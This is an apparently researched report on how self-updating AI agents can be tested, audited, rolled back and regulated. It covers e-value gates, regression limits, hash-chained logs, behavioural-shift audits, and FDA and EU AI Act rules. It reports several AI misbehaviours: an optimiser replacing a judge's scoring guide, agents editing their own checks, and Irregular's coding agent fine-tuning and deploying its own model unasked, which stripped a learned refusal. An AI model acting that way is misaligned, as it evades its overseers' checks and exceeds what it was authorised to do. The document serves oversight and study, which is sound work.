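The required evidence grows slowly with the number of updates. To show a violation rate below 1% when no violations are observed, the first update would need 368 cases, the tenth 766 and the fiftieth 1,079. The operator has to check that the shares in the schedule don't add up to more than the intended budget. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* gives an example of a plausible formula whose shares total 1.69 times that budget.

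An operator who watches results come in and stops as soon as the candidate is ahead may also mistake luck for improvement. An ordinary statistical test is valid for a sample size fixed in advance, and each extra look raises the chance of a false positive. E-values are a measure of evidence that remains valid under continuous checking.

An e-value works like the bankroll of a gambler who bets that the candidate is better. The bankroll starts at 1. For each case i, let Xᵢ be +1 if only the candidate handles it correctly, −1 if only the old version does, and 0 if they do equally well. The gambler chooses a fraction λ between 0 and 1 in advance, and after n cases has

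Eₙ = (1 + λX₁)(1 + λX₂) … (1 + λXₙ).

If the candidate is no better than the old version, these bets don't make money on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the bankroll E ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. The operator can therefore check E after every case and admit the candidate as soon as E reaches 20 for a 5% error rate, or 40 for the first update's 2.5% share.

In the earlier example of an update that fixed 60 cases and broke 40 in a test of 1,000, a bet of λ = 0.2 gives E = 1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰, or about 7.5, which is below both thresholds. If the same pattern continued for another 1,000 cases, E would reach 56 and the update would pass. A conventional test of the first 1,000 cases would have given a p-value of about 2.8%, which passes at the 5% level, so a test that allows looking at the results at any time can need more cases to pass the same update.

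The retailer can also bet on compliance. It could test the claim that the violation rate is 1% or more by multiplying E by 1.01 after each clean case and by 0.01 after each violation. E would reach 20 after 302 clean cases, only three more than the fixed test needs. But a single violation would cut E by 99%, so the retailer would need smaller bets if it expected a few violations.

### Statistical Gödel Machines

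Schmidhuber's Gödel machine adopts a change only after proving that it is useful. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the proof with a statistical test and a shared error budget. Their method, which they have since revised, doesn't propose changes. It decides which ones to adopt:

1. A separate system proposes changes and may screen them on development data.
2. The operator selects one candidate and fixes everything that affects the test: the candidate, the current version, the score, the way of sampling cases and the statistical rule.
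3. The operator reserves the error share αₖ before seeing any results.
4. The test compares the two versions on the same fresh cases. The candidate replaces the current version if the evidence passes the threshold, for example when E ≥ 1/αₖ.
5. The operator records the result and the share spent, including for failed or interrupted tests, and the next proposal starts from whichever version won.

The score must be a single number, such as the share of requests that the agent resolves. Wu and colleagues define a false commitment as adopting a candidate whose true average score is no higher than the current version's, so even adopting a change with no effect counts as an error. They prove that the probability of ever making a false commitment is at most δ. If the score and the mix of cases stay the same, and the agent changes only through this procedure, its true average score never falls, with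 probability at least 1 − δ.

This holds only if each test is valid given everything that led to the choice of candidate. If developers see any confirmation cases and then adjust the candidate, those results no longer count as fresh evidence. The agent must also be unable to change the evaluator, access to test data or the record of how much of the budget has been used. Wahi's optimiser, which replaced a judge's scoring guide with a placeholder, would violate this condition. Restarting the software must not reset the count of tests.

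The proof covers only the chosen score, so the retailer would need a separate test of the 1% limit, with its own error budget. It should accept a candidate only if the candidate passes both tests.

Wu and colleagues' first experiment adjusted a program for numerical integration, for which they could calculate exactly whether each change helped. The experiment had 2,000 runs, each with 40 rounds of proposals. The table gives the results at the looser of two accuracy requirements.

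| Rule for adopting a change | Runs with a false commitment | Problems solved at the end | Paired comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick screen on eight cases | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Screen, then a separate test at 5% | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Screen, then a test with a shared 5% budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

Proper testing prevented bad changes, but it needed about nine times as many comparisons as quick screening and gained less than two points over it. The shared budget did no better than separate tests. At the stricter accuracy requirement, quick screening made no errors, and the extra testing gained nothing.

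A second set of simulations mixed helpful, useless and harmful changes. False commitments occurred in 3.4% to 4.0% of runs with separate tests, and in 0.15% to 0.2% with the shared budget. Separate tests produced far fewer errors than the 92% calculation might suggest, probably because screening removed many useless changes first and e-value tests often have error rates below their stated level. Nearly all of the false commitments that the shared budget prevented were to changes with no effect, so preventing them had little benefit. The shared budget also blocked real improvements. When the largest available gains were small, it accepted an average of 0.32 per run, compared with 1.30 for separate tests.

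In the third experiment, the researchers trained an image classifier and used the gate twice. The first candidate alone was right on 3,941 of 25,000 sampled comparisons, and the old version alone was right on 954. The gate admitted the candidate, and accuracy on images set aside for a final check rose from 65.4% to 77.4%. The second candidate scored 0.43 points higher than the first on development data, but in the fresh comparison it alone was right 401 times and the first alone was right 405 times, so the gate kept the first. This illustrates why the confirmation data should be separate from the development data, but two decisions can't establish a long-run error rate.

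None of these experiments involved a language-model agent. Wu and colleagues no longer count some earlier results as certified improvements, because the statistical bounds in their own graphs didn't support that claim.

### A gate for a coding agent

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* applies similar tests to language-model agents in a system called SEA. SEA keeps the base model frozen, and none of the reported runs trained any of the model's weights. Instead, a small component learns which of several written strategies to add to the agent's instructions, and other components can change the harness.

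SEA's gate for harness edits runs the old and new versions on the same tasks. It admits an edit if

LCB(R_new − R_old) − ε·W₁(R_new, R_old) ≥ −tolerance.

LCB is a lower confidence bound on the average gain in reward, and it stays valid under repeated checking. The second term is the Wasserstein distance between the two versions' rewards, multiplied by a sensitivity ε that the operator has to assume. This term makes the bound stricter to allow for the agent changing its own future tasks. Sengupta, who designed SEA, describes this combination of published methods as unproven when the agent also generates its own proposals.

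On 52 coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the full SEA system raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with GLM 5.2 and from 29 to 34 with GPT-5.5. The comparison runs kept the surrounding software but switched off SEA's algorithms, so the software alone doesn't explain the gains. But each figure comes from a single run.

The gate for harness edits played no part in either gain. Sengupta switched it off in the full system because each round took about 90 minutes, compared with about 7 for the other controllers together. When he ran the gate alone with GPT-5.5, it admitted no edits, yet the agent solved 36 tasks, more than with the full system. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* attributes this to chance, since the agent was still using the comparison configuration, which had solved 29 in another run. If so, two runs of the same configuration differed by seven tasks, more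 than either reported gain. The evidence that SEA improves agents is therefore weak, and there is no evidence yet on whether its gate chooses good edits.

### Small losses that add up

SEA's rule allows a tolerance below zero, so an edit can pass even if it makes the agent slightly worse. A tolerance is often reasonable, because a change may bring benefits that the score doesn't measure, such as faster replies. But if ten updates each lower the score by half a percentage point, the agent loses five points even though each update passed.

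Researchers who study medical approvals call this bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) examines rules for automatically deciding whether to approve updates to medical software that uses machine learning. In its simulations, bio-creep occurred regularly under simple policies that didn't control the overall error rate. Two policies that controlled that rate limited bio-creep without blocking many more useful updates.

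A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), explains that errors in the tests can also accumulate into a gradual decline. The earlier policies protect against this only if the data are independent and come from the same distribution throughout. A refund agent's customers change with the seasons and with how lenient the agent is, so the retailer can't rely on this protection.

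A gate that requires every update to strictly improve a score prevents gradual decline in that score, apart from statistical errors, but performance on other cases can still decline. For example, ten updates that each improve lost-parcel cases could each make the agent a little worse at damaged goods. The retailer could limit the total decline for each kind of case, measured from the version that people last approved. If the limit is one point and earlier updates have lost 0.8, the next update can lose at most 0.2.

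### Counting fixes and regressions separately

A strict requirement to improve can also let through an update that fixes many cases but breaks others. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) tests a gate that sets a separate limit on regressions. In the test, a simulated agent screens alerts about the people behind a loan application and flags a case if, for example, someone with a politically sensitive position owns at least 25% of the company. Partway through each run, the regulator's interpretation of the rules changes, and the agent flags too many cases until it adapts.

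A candidate change usually targets one kind of error. Let n be the number of past cases where that error is possible, b the number of errors the candidate fixes among them, and c the number it introduces. The estimated gain is ĝ = (b − c)/n. Let C be the set of all past cases that the current version handles correctly, and r the number of those that the candidate gets wrong. The gate admits the candidate if

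ĝ − 1.96·√( (b + c)/n² − (b − c)²/n³ ) > 0 and r/|C| ≤ 0.005.

The first condition requires a statistically clear gain, and the second limits regressions to 0.5% of previously correct cases. The refund update with 60 fixes and 40 regressions in 1,000 cases would just pass the first condition, because the lower bound on its gain is 0.04 percentage points. It would fail the second, because it breaks 40 of the 900 previously correct cases, or 4.4%.

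Akhtyamov's gate rejected one change that would have stopped the agent from treating official designations as a reason to flag anyone. The change removed 287 false alarms and introduced only 4, but it also made the agent wrong on 864 of the 6,696 cases it had handled correctly, mostly by clearing people it should have flagged. Later in the same run, the gate admitted a different way of calculating ownership, which cut false alarms by 26 percentage points and broke only 21 correct cases.

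Over 90 runs, the gate admitted 144 of 7,449 candidate changes, and none of them increased errors on past cases withheld from the gate. Akhtyamov then replaced the gate with a simple check of whether a candidate made fewer visible errors in recent cases. This check admitted 550 changes, 309 of them harmful, and in 49 of its 90 runs the agent ended up missing more than 10% of the cases it should have flagged.

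The simple check failed because the simulation reviewed every flagged case but only 5% of cleared ones. That review exposed the false alarms but left most missed cases undetected, so the easiest way to reduce visible errors was to stop flagging. A gate based on complaints about the refund agent would have the same fault, since customers rarely complain about money they shouldn't have received.

The agent in this experiment was a fixed rule with a 2% chance of a random error, and a random search proposed changes from a short list that included the correct one. Neither used a language model. Akhtyamov measured whether the gate could select good changes, but a language model that rewrites instructions freely could propose changes with much less predictable side effects.

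Akhtyamov also calls the check on held-back cases weak. Those cases came from the same period as the gate's own and were labeled by the same rule, so a change that passed on one half would nearly always pass on the other. After the rule change, the gated agent missed only about 2% of the cases it should have flagged in every group of runs, which is better evidence. The gate also had no shared error budget, although it tested about 83 candidates per run against the same archive. This may not have mattered with roughly 8,000 test cases and a strict limit on regressions, but a retailer with a few hundred cases would have more reason to worry.

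### When the gate blocks a change that is needed

A gate with outdated test cases can keep an agent from adapting. In one experiment, Akhtyamov left the old labels on past cases after the regulator's interpretation changed. The gate rejected all 8,490 candidates, including 470 that proposed exactly the right change. It rejected the correct change because, under the old labels, that change appeared only to add errors.

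His solution is to write the new rule as a short program and apply it to the stored facts of each old case. For the refund agent, the correct decision on a return after 45 days would change from "pay" to "decline" when the retailer shortened the returns period from 60 days to 30. People therefore still decide what counts as correct, and the agent looks for a way to achieve it. If they make a mistake in the rule, the gate will enforce it.

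Relabelling works only if the old records contain the facts the new rule depends on. If the retailer began to require a photograph of damaged goods, its records couldn't show whether earlier customers would have supplied one. It would have to remove those cases from the test or have staff collect new cases.

The limit on regressions can also be too strict. In Akhtyamov's most severe structural change, the correct update altered the agent's output on so many cases that random errors alone pushed it over the 0.5% limit. The gate rejected the correct update 24 times, and the agent recovered in only five of ten runs. With the limit doubled to 1%, it recovered in all ten. No harmful change got through at either setting, so the experiment can't show how much the looser limit reduces protection.

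Language models are often less consistent than Akhtyamov's simulated agent. In the earlier example, rerunning the refund agent turned 25 of 900 correct answers (2.8%) wrong, so even an unchanged agent would fail a 0.5% limit. With repeated runs, the gate could count a regression only where the new version succeeds clearly less often than the old one.

When tests share an error budget, each one is harder to pass than the last. For one of their simulations, Wu and colleagues calculated the chance of admitting a modest improvement with at most 512 observations per test. It was 29% at a constant 5% error level, but 4.6% for the tenth update under the shared budget. At the tenth update's error level, no test with that many observations could have had more than a 14.6% chance of admitting the improvement. Wu and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, an endless series of such tests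 will almost surely admit only a finite number of changes.

The retailer can compensate by testing more cases, or by sending fewer and better proposals to the gate. It could also start a new 5% budget each year, but the guarantee would cover only one year at a time. Over ten years, the allowed chance of admitting at least one useless change could reach 50%.

Rejecting an update is safe only if the current version is still acceptable. If a retailer cuts its returns period from 60 days to 30, an agent that still follows the old rule makes an unauthorised refund every time it pays for a return on day 45. If no update is approved in time, the retailer should stop the agent from making those payments or send the cases to staff. A temporary block on payments after day 30 can't create new unauthorised refunds, so it needs less evidence on that point than a change that lets the agent pay in more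 situations. The retailer must still check that the block reads dates correctly and doesn't refuse customers who returned their goods on time.

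## Can an auditor reconstruct what changed and why?

Suppose a customer complains in November that the refund agent rejected a kind of claim it paid in May. The agent has had a dozen updates since May. An auditor has to find out which update changed the decision, what prompted it and who approved it, perhaps after the people involved have left the company.

Pu and colleagues want reviewers to be able to identify what changed in each update and why it was accepted, and to correct or reverse its effects even after later versions have built on it. Ordinary release notes aren't enough, because a self-updating agent's own cases and critiques are part of the explanation. The table shows what a record of the lost-parcel update might contain, using invented details.

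| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Versions | Before: harness 41, fingerprint 7c1e… After: harness 42, fingerprint b90d… Weights unchanged |
| Cause | The agent handed forty lost-parcel cases to staff, 3–17 May |
| Data | The forty case numbers, with transcripts, tool results and the courier's records as they stood in May |
| Critique | "Open the courier's tracking record before deciding what to do about a missing parcel." Written by judge model, version 5 |
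| Change | New instruction: "If a customer reports a missing parcel and the courier's record shows no delivery, refund in full." |
| Rejected draft | The same instruction without the condition about the courier's record. It failed on parcels that customers had signed for |
| Test result | 4,000 fresh cases: 2,888 resolved, up from 2,800; 22 unauthorised refunds (limit 28); 8 previously resolved cases lost |
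| Approver | Head of refunds, 21 May |
| Way back | Restore harness 41, then review every refund paid under harness 42 |
| Previous record | Fingerprint of record 41 |

The retailer has to store the courier's records as they stood in May, because the courier may correct them later. It should also record the judge's version, because another version might have criticised the cases differently. It should keep the rejected draft too, since a change that passes on the second attempt is less likely to have passed by chance than one that passes on the hundredth. Akhtyamov logs rejected candidates for his simulated credit-screening agent. In one run, 25 were rejected before the first one passed.

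### Can anyone read a change to the weights?

Akhtyamov argues that a regulated company should let an agent change only its harness, because only harness changes can be reviewed properly. A supervisor expects a change to have a cause, a test, an approver and a way to reverse it. A harness edit can easily have all four, because it is a difference between two texts, affects a named part of the agent, and can be reversed by restoring the old text. He thinks a weight update naturally has none of them, because it shifts many numbers at once and nobody can break it down into named changes.

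This argument is overstated. The retailer can give an adapter a version number, store the conversations and settings that produced it, test it, have a manager approve it and unload it if something goes wrong. But nobody can read the adapter, because none of its numbers stands for an instruction such as "open the courier's record". The training data is only a rough guide to what the update does, since even harmless data can weaken a model's refusals.

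A harness edit is readable, but its effects can also be surprising. Wahi's auditing model approved edits that made results worse, and the harmful effect of AFlow's optimised workflow was not visible in its text. The retailer therefore has to test both kinds of update.

Readability is still an advantage, because a person can object to a rule before anyone has thought of a test for it. For example, a manager would immediately see the problem with a written rule to decline refund-only requests from customers who often return goods. If training had put the same behavior into the weights, the retailer might not discover it unless its test cases included such customers.

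The advantage shrinks as the harness grows. In Akhtyamov's simulation, the harness was between 151 and 253 characters long, so anyone could read all of it. A deployed agent may have thousands of stored lessons, and a new lesson can interact with any of them. Akhtyamov expects operators will need to limit the length of the text and the number of rules once a language model writes the edits.

Weight changes may also become easier to describe. The November preprint *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes a model that edited some of its own weights directly, without training. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the model has 27 billion weights and received them along with graded answers to practice math problems. It could run itself up to 20 times to test an edit before submitting or withdrawing it. The best edit raised accuracy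 on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%.

An auditor could list the numbers that such an edit changed and ask why the model chose them, much as with a line of code. But the model withdrew its edit in five of the eight sessions reported for the main procedure, which suggests that even the model had to try an edit to find out what it would do. The evidence is limited to one family of models and to mathematics, and The Rio Times found no independent replication. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or made edits that broke them. The researchers want a person to approve every model produced this way.

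### Hash-chained logs

A record is useful only if nobody can secretly rewrite it. The fingerprints in the sample record are hashes. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that produces the same string.

In a hash-chained log, each record's hash also depends on the hash before it:

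hₖ = H(recordₖ, hₖ₋₁)

H is the hash function, recordₖ is the k-th record and hₖ₋₁ is the hash of the record before it. If someone changes the test result in record 42, that record's hash changes and no longer matches the hash stored in record 43. Deleting a record or swapping two of them breaks the chain in the same way. Akhtyamov's gate writes each record before it deploys the change, so no change can reach customers through the gate without leaving an entry. All 540 logs from his experiments, containing 43,814 records, passed verification. This confirms that the check accepts intact logs, but it doesn't test the check against an attacker.

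Someone who controls the whole log can rewrite record 42 and recompute every later hash. They can also cut off the newest records, which leaves a shorter but valid chain. The retailer can guard against both by regularly sending the latest hash to an outsider, such as its auditor, who can later check that the log still contains it.

A chain also doesn't guarantee that its entries are true. An entry that lists the head of refunds as the approver doesn't prove that she read the change. In Akhtyamov's simulation, the identity on each record was the gate's own service account, and no person approved anything.

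Like the gate's tests, the log must be out of the agent's reach. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) examined records of real runs and found that self-improving agents sometimes make edits that undermine their own checks. Pu and colleagues warn that oversight may weaken if the improvement process can change the procedures for auditing and rollback. The retailer should therefore run the gate and store the log under an account that the agent can't use.

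A detailed log creates a privacy problem because the evidence includes customers' messages and addresses. The retailer could store them separately and put only their hashes in the chain. It could then delete a customer's data without breaking the chain, but an auditor could no longer rerun a test that depended on that data.

### When the provider changes the model

Even a perfect log of the retailer's own changes may not explain what the agent did. Many companies use a language model run by a provider, who can change it. Akhtyamov therefore distinguishes auditable changes from reproducible behaviour. Even with his log, two identical harnesses can behave differently if the provider updates the model, the settings for choosing words differ, or a tool or search returns different data.

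Providers don't always make such changes visible. Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, quotes a notice from Anthropic about safeguards in its model Claude Fable 5 that users wouldn't see. According to the notice, these safeguards could limit the model's effectiveness by altering the prompt, changing the model's internal activations or applying a small amount of fine-tuning. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Willison believed it was the first time the company had announced silent interventions of this kind.

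The safeguards seem to have been aimed at AI research, so a refund agent would probably never trigger them. But they show how hard it is to detect a narrow change from outside. If 0.03% of requests are affected, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 26% chance of including an affected one.

Akhtyamov recommends making behaviour as reproducible as possible by fixing the model version and settings, recording what each tool returned, and regularly running the same set of prompts to see whether the answers change. With the recorded tool results, an auditor can at least rerun the disputed claim with the courier data the agent saw. If the provider has withdrawn the old model, an exact rerun is impossible, and the auditor has to rely on the stored conversation.

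### Detecting a change that nobody announced

An auditor who compares an agent's answers to a fixed set of prompts needs to decide how many different answers should cause concern. A useful test must distinguish a real change from ordinary variation between runs.

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, designed a test for an outsider who can only send prompts to a model and read its answers. A regulator might use it to check that a company still runs the version it had certified. The test works as follows:

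1. The auditor chooses a behaviour and a program that scores it from 0 to 1.
2. The auditor sends each prompt to the approved version and to the current one, and the program scores both answers.
3. A small neural network, trained on the earlier scores, bets on how the two versions' scores differ.
4. If the bets make enough money, the auditor concludes that the behaviour has changed.

This is the betting method behind e-values, with a network choosing the bets. If b is the approved version's score, b′ is the current version's and φ is the network's output for a score, each prompt multiplies the bankroll by

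(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε.

As before, a threshold of 20 keeps the false-alarm rate to at most 5%. The tolerance ε sets how large a change in the pattern of scores must be to count, and at zero any change counts. A retailer that updates its agent every week expects some change, so it would choose a larger ε. This makes every bet more expensive, so betting on small shifts is no longer profitable.

To test the method, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three models to undo their safety training and saved ten altered versions of each. They tested for changes in toxicity, with ε set to zero. With Llama 3, the test detected the least altered versions almost 80% of the time within 2,000 samples and needed fewer samples for larger changes. When they compared each original model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

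The test covers only the behaviour that the auditor scores. If the auditor scored only toxicity, the test would miss an agent that paid the wrong people but remained polite. Because the test compares overall patterns of scores, it would also miss unauthorised refunds that moved from one group of customers to another while the total stayed the same.

Detecting a change in rare behaviour takes many prompts. Suppose the share of cases with an unauthorised refund doubled from 0.6% to 1.2%. Even with the best possible bets, the auditor would typically need to run about 2,900 cases through both versions before the bankroll reached 20. For a rise from 5% to 10%, the auditor would need about 330. The auditor also needs access to the approved version or a large store of its answers, which may be hard to get if a provider has withdrawn that version.

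An auditor who has both versions' weights can compare the files' hashes to check whether anything changed, then compare the weights themselves to find which layers changed most. The auditor can also run the same text through both models and compare their internal activations or the probabilities they give to each word. This can locate a change, as when Qi and colleagues traced the effect of harmful fine-tuning to the start of a model's answers.

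An auditor would find it much harder to tell from the weights what a change means. Given Ponkshe and colleagues' results, even a large change along the supposed safety directions doesn't show that safety was lost, so the auditor would still have to test the model's behaviour.

Language models might eventually help auditors reconstruct changes. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* reports a claim by Massachusetts Institute of Technology researchers that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, worked out from a small model's weights alone that the small model had been trained to play Pong. Astra also repaired a known fault in a small language model by changing its weights. But these models were thousands of times smaller than Astra. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who wasn't involved, thought Astra could probably do this only because it had been trained on people's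 earlier experiments.

### Storing improvements that an auditor can rerun

The auditor's work would be easier if each improvement came as a separate piece that could be tested again on its own. Huang and Huang (2025), in *Audited Skill-Graph Self-Improvement for Agentic LLMs*, propose building an agent's improvements out of such pieces, which they call skills:

1. The system records everything the agent does, including its tool calls and their results.
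2. A separate program looks for successful sequences of actions that the agent could reuse, and turns each into a skill with conditions that must hold before and after its use.
3. A verifier reruns the skill on new tasks and checks the conditions.
4. If the skill passes, the system adds it to a graph that records which skills can be combined and in what order.

For the refund agent, one skill might handle lost parcels. Before using it, the agent must verify the customer's identity and find no delivery in the courier's record. Afterwards, the amount paid must equal the amount authorised. If a later update caused wrong payments, the auditor could rerun each skill's tests to find which skill had failed, instead of searching the whole agent.

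Each decision to admit a skill comes with a bundle of evidence that includes the tool calls, their outputs (or hashes of the outputs), the test results and the verifier version. A third party can use the bundle to repeat the test. The verifier doesn't rely on the agent's explanation of its own work.

Huang and Huang offer a design and a plan for evaluating it, but no measured results. Their working prototype handles simple tasks with exact answers, and it turns a success into a skill only if it took a single tool call. Its tools are easy to rerun because they always return the same output for the same input and change nothing outside the program. A refund tool moves money, so the auditor would need a simulated payment system or recorded responses to rerun it. Huang and Huang acknowledge that unpredictable environments need recordings, controlled test conditions or statistical testing. They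 also warn that a skill whose conditions are too weak can pass its tests and still fail in unusual cases.

### Undoing a change

According to the sample record, the change can be undone, which is simple when the change is one sentence of instructions. Other changes are harder to undo. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that raises a time limit from 30 to 60 seconds. To undo this, the system must have recorded either the old value or the fact that no limit existed before. An undo procedure written for one copy of the agent may also be wrong for another. For example, setting the limit back to 30 would introduce an error in a copy that had started at 45.

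Sah and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, 600 tasks that required it to change a simulated harness and supply a way to undo the change. They tested each undo on many starting configurations, including 40 that the model never saw. Of these 40, 20 resembled the original and 20 were structured differently, and the undo had to restore at least 19 in each group. The model improved the harness in 478 tasks, but the undo failed in 197 of these. A retailer that tested only whether a change helped would have accepted all 478.

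When asked to try again with ordinary feedback, the model repaired none of the 197 cases. In 143 of them, the available undo commands couldn't restore everything needed, such as a file or the order of processing steps. When the researchers added suitable commands, the model repaired 142 of these. In another 48 cases, the original commands were enough, but the model needed a description of exactly what its undo had failed to restore. With that information, it repaired 38. With both the extra commands and the detailed information, it repaired 133 of the 143, slightly fewer than with the commands alone, though this drop didn't recur with a second model.

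These results support checking that an undo works before accepting a change, but they don't establish that every harness needs a custom undo procedure. The experiments reversed each change immediately, and in that case saving a copy of the whole harness and restoring it is simpler and may work just as well. A custom undo should be more useful when the retailer wants to remove update 42 but keep updates 43 to 50, because restoring the old copy would erase those too.

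Neither approach undoes what the agent did in the meantime, but the retailer can search the log's data entries for later updates trained on version 42's conversations, then retest or withdraw the resulting versions.

### When an agent replaces its own model

So far, we have assumed that changes go through the gate. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026 by the AI security company Irregular, describes an agent that changed its own model while doing routine maintenance.

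Irregular set up an application that translated plain-language requests into an invented query language called kelp. The same model powered both the application and the coding agent that maintained it. The model was from Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, according to TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*. The application initially got every kelp query in the test wrong. Irregular told the coding agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to make the system handle their queries.

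The agent had access to the application's code, the model's weights, training software and the means to deploy a new version. It concluded that the model was causing the problem, fine-tuned it and replaced the original with the new version. The new model then powered the application and every future copy of the coding agent. The instructions hadn't mentioned training a model, changing its weights or deploying it.

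Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when the application itself offered a clear fix. The model's ability also mattered, since capable models proposed fine-tuning even when nothing in the task or code suggested it, but they completed the whole update less reliably. The experiment was set up to make retraining possible, so it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary companies.

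The replacement could have lasting side effects. TechRadar reports that Irregular planted six invented details in the training data and that the new model could reproduce three of them: an access key, an email address and a home address. Deleting the original data wouldn't remove them from the model. In another experiment, the agent's retraining removed a refusal the model had learned, which affected every service that used the model.

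An auditor might find little about such an update in the log beyond a request to fix wrong answers and a note that the agent had fixed them. The log would contain no critique, test result or approval for the new weights. The agent also hadn't broken an explicit rule. Training a model and deploying one can each be normal engineering work, and Irregular points out that together they can produce a lasting change that nobody separately authorised.

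Irregular recommends controls on whether an agent may modify the model, and on how people evaluate and approve the result. For the retailer, this means stating in each maintenance task whether training is allowed, and not giving one agent both the training tools and the power to deploy. Each time the server starts, it could also compare the model's hash with the one in the last approved record, and load the model only if the hashes match. This would stop an unapproved replacement even if the agent had left no trace in the log, provided the agent can't change the check.

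## What do regulators require of a system that changes after approval?

A regulator approves a product based on tests of a particular version. A self-updating agent soon differs from that version, so the approval may describe a system that nobody uses any more. If the refund agent needed official approval, the retailer would have had to reapply for each of the dozen updates since May or stop updating it.

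A retailer's refund agent will rarely need regulatory approval, but medical software and systems that assess borrowers face stricter rules. Regulators in both fields have had to decide which changes a company may make without going through approval again. In the most developed approach, the regulator assesses the planned changes together with the original product.

### Approving changes in advance

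In the United States, the maker of a medical device generally needs a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A law passed in December 2022 allows the maker to skip this step if the change follows a plan that the FDA has already authorised. The agency explained what it expects for AI in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The FDA's current version (2025), dated August 2025, asks for the same three parts:

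1. A description of the planned modifications. The 2024 text recommends a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test.
2. A modification protocol, which sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It includes pass marks set in advance.
3. An impact assessment, which covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect.

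A plan for the refund agent might describe a single modification, which is to retrain the agent on lost-parcel cases so that it resolves more requests. The protocol could require the retrained agent to issue at most 28 unauthorised refunds in a test on 4,000 fresh cases. The impact assessment would cover whether this training could make the agent worse at handling claims for damaged goods.

The 2024 text recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the latest version, which helps catch small losses that add up. If an update misses its pass mark, the maker must record the failure and not implement the update. The maker may test again if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. Retesting is reasonable when, say, a file was corrupt, but each repeat gives a bad update another chance to pass by luck.

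FDA officials described change plans as fully optional in a webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025), since a maker can still send in a new submission for each significant change. The guidance isn't binding, but a maker with an authorised plan must follow that plan. Departing from it can make the device illegal to sell, and the FDA may seize the device or seek a court order. Changing the plan usually requires a new submission, so a self-updating device couldn't lower its own pass marks.

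Two hypothetical cases in the 2024 text show how narrow the permission is. Both involve hospital software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as the software's sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it detects) stays within a set margin of the original's. In the first case, the retrained model meets these conditions, and the maker can release it without a new submission. In the second, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The maker would need a new submission to offer prediction as a use of the device, because the plan included no test of predictions.

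In the second case, the plan allows a maker to retrain software that recommends ventilator settings. The maker can't obtain the reference standard named in the protocol (the agreed way of establishing the right answer), so it uses a different one. The FDA would require a new submission even though the plan covered the retraining. A retailer that replaced the courier's records with a model's opinion halfway through testing would have made the same kind of change.

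### An authorised plan, and the question of continuous learning

Fibresolve, software for diagnosing a lung-scarring disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has an authorised plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how its makers used the plan to retrain the model without a new submission. According to the paper, the new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity and for specificity (the share of people without the disease whom the software correctly clears). No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The makers also had to compare the two versions in subgroups of patients to confirm that the new one was not meaningfully worse for any subgroup.

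Fibresolve's model is locked, meaning it stays the same between releases. It is therefore an example of planned retraining rather than continuous learning.

The FDA allows for continuous learning, which it defines as changes to the model that software makes automatically. It considers plans for such changes case by case, weighing the device's benefits and risks, the particular changes and the agency's experience with earlier plans. It suggests that makers limit what automatic updates can do, and recommends that they discuss their plans with the agency before applying. Makers must also state how often updates will happen and whether every device will receive the same one.

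This would suit a system that regularly adjusts a threshold within fixed limits better than an agent that writes its own instructions. The FDA wants specific changes, but a self-improving agent is appealing largely because it finds changes nobody listed. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* raises a similar objection in discussing a European proposal to introduce change plans for medical devices. Such plans cover only changes the maker can anticipate when it applies, and makers of innovative AI devices often can't anticipate them. Without a plan, the cost of repeated assessment often leads makers to sell a model that never changes, even though its accuracy may decline as patients and clinical practice change.

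### What counts as a new system under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places its strictest requirements for permitted systems on those it classes as high-risk, including systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider (usually the company that developed it) must check that it meets the Act's requirements, a process called conformity assessment. Providers of credit-assessment systems do this themselves, without an outside body, so they also make the first judgement about whether a later change needs a new assessment. They must be able to defend that judgement to the authorities.

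Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change, made after the system enters the market, that the provider didn't plan for in the initial assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. An unplanned change isn't automatically substantial. Correcting a spelling mistake in a message to staff, for example, shouldn't affect compliance.

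Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn, and to its performance, don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the time of the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. This resembles the FDA's approach, but the Act doesn't set out the contents of a plan in the same detail.

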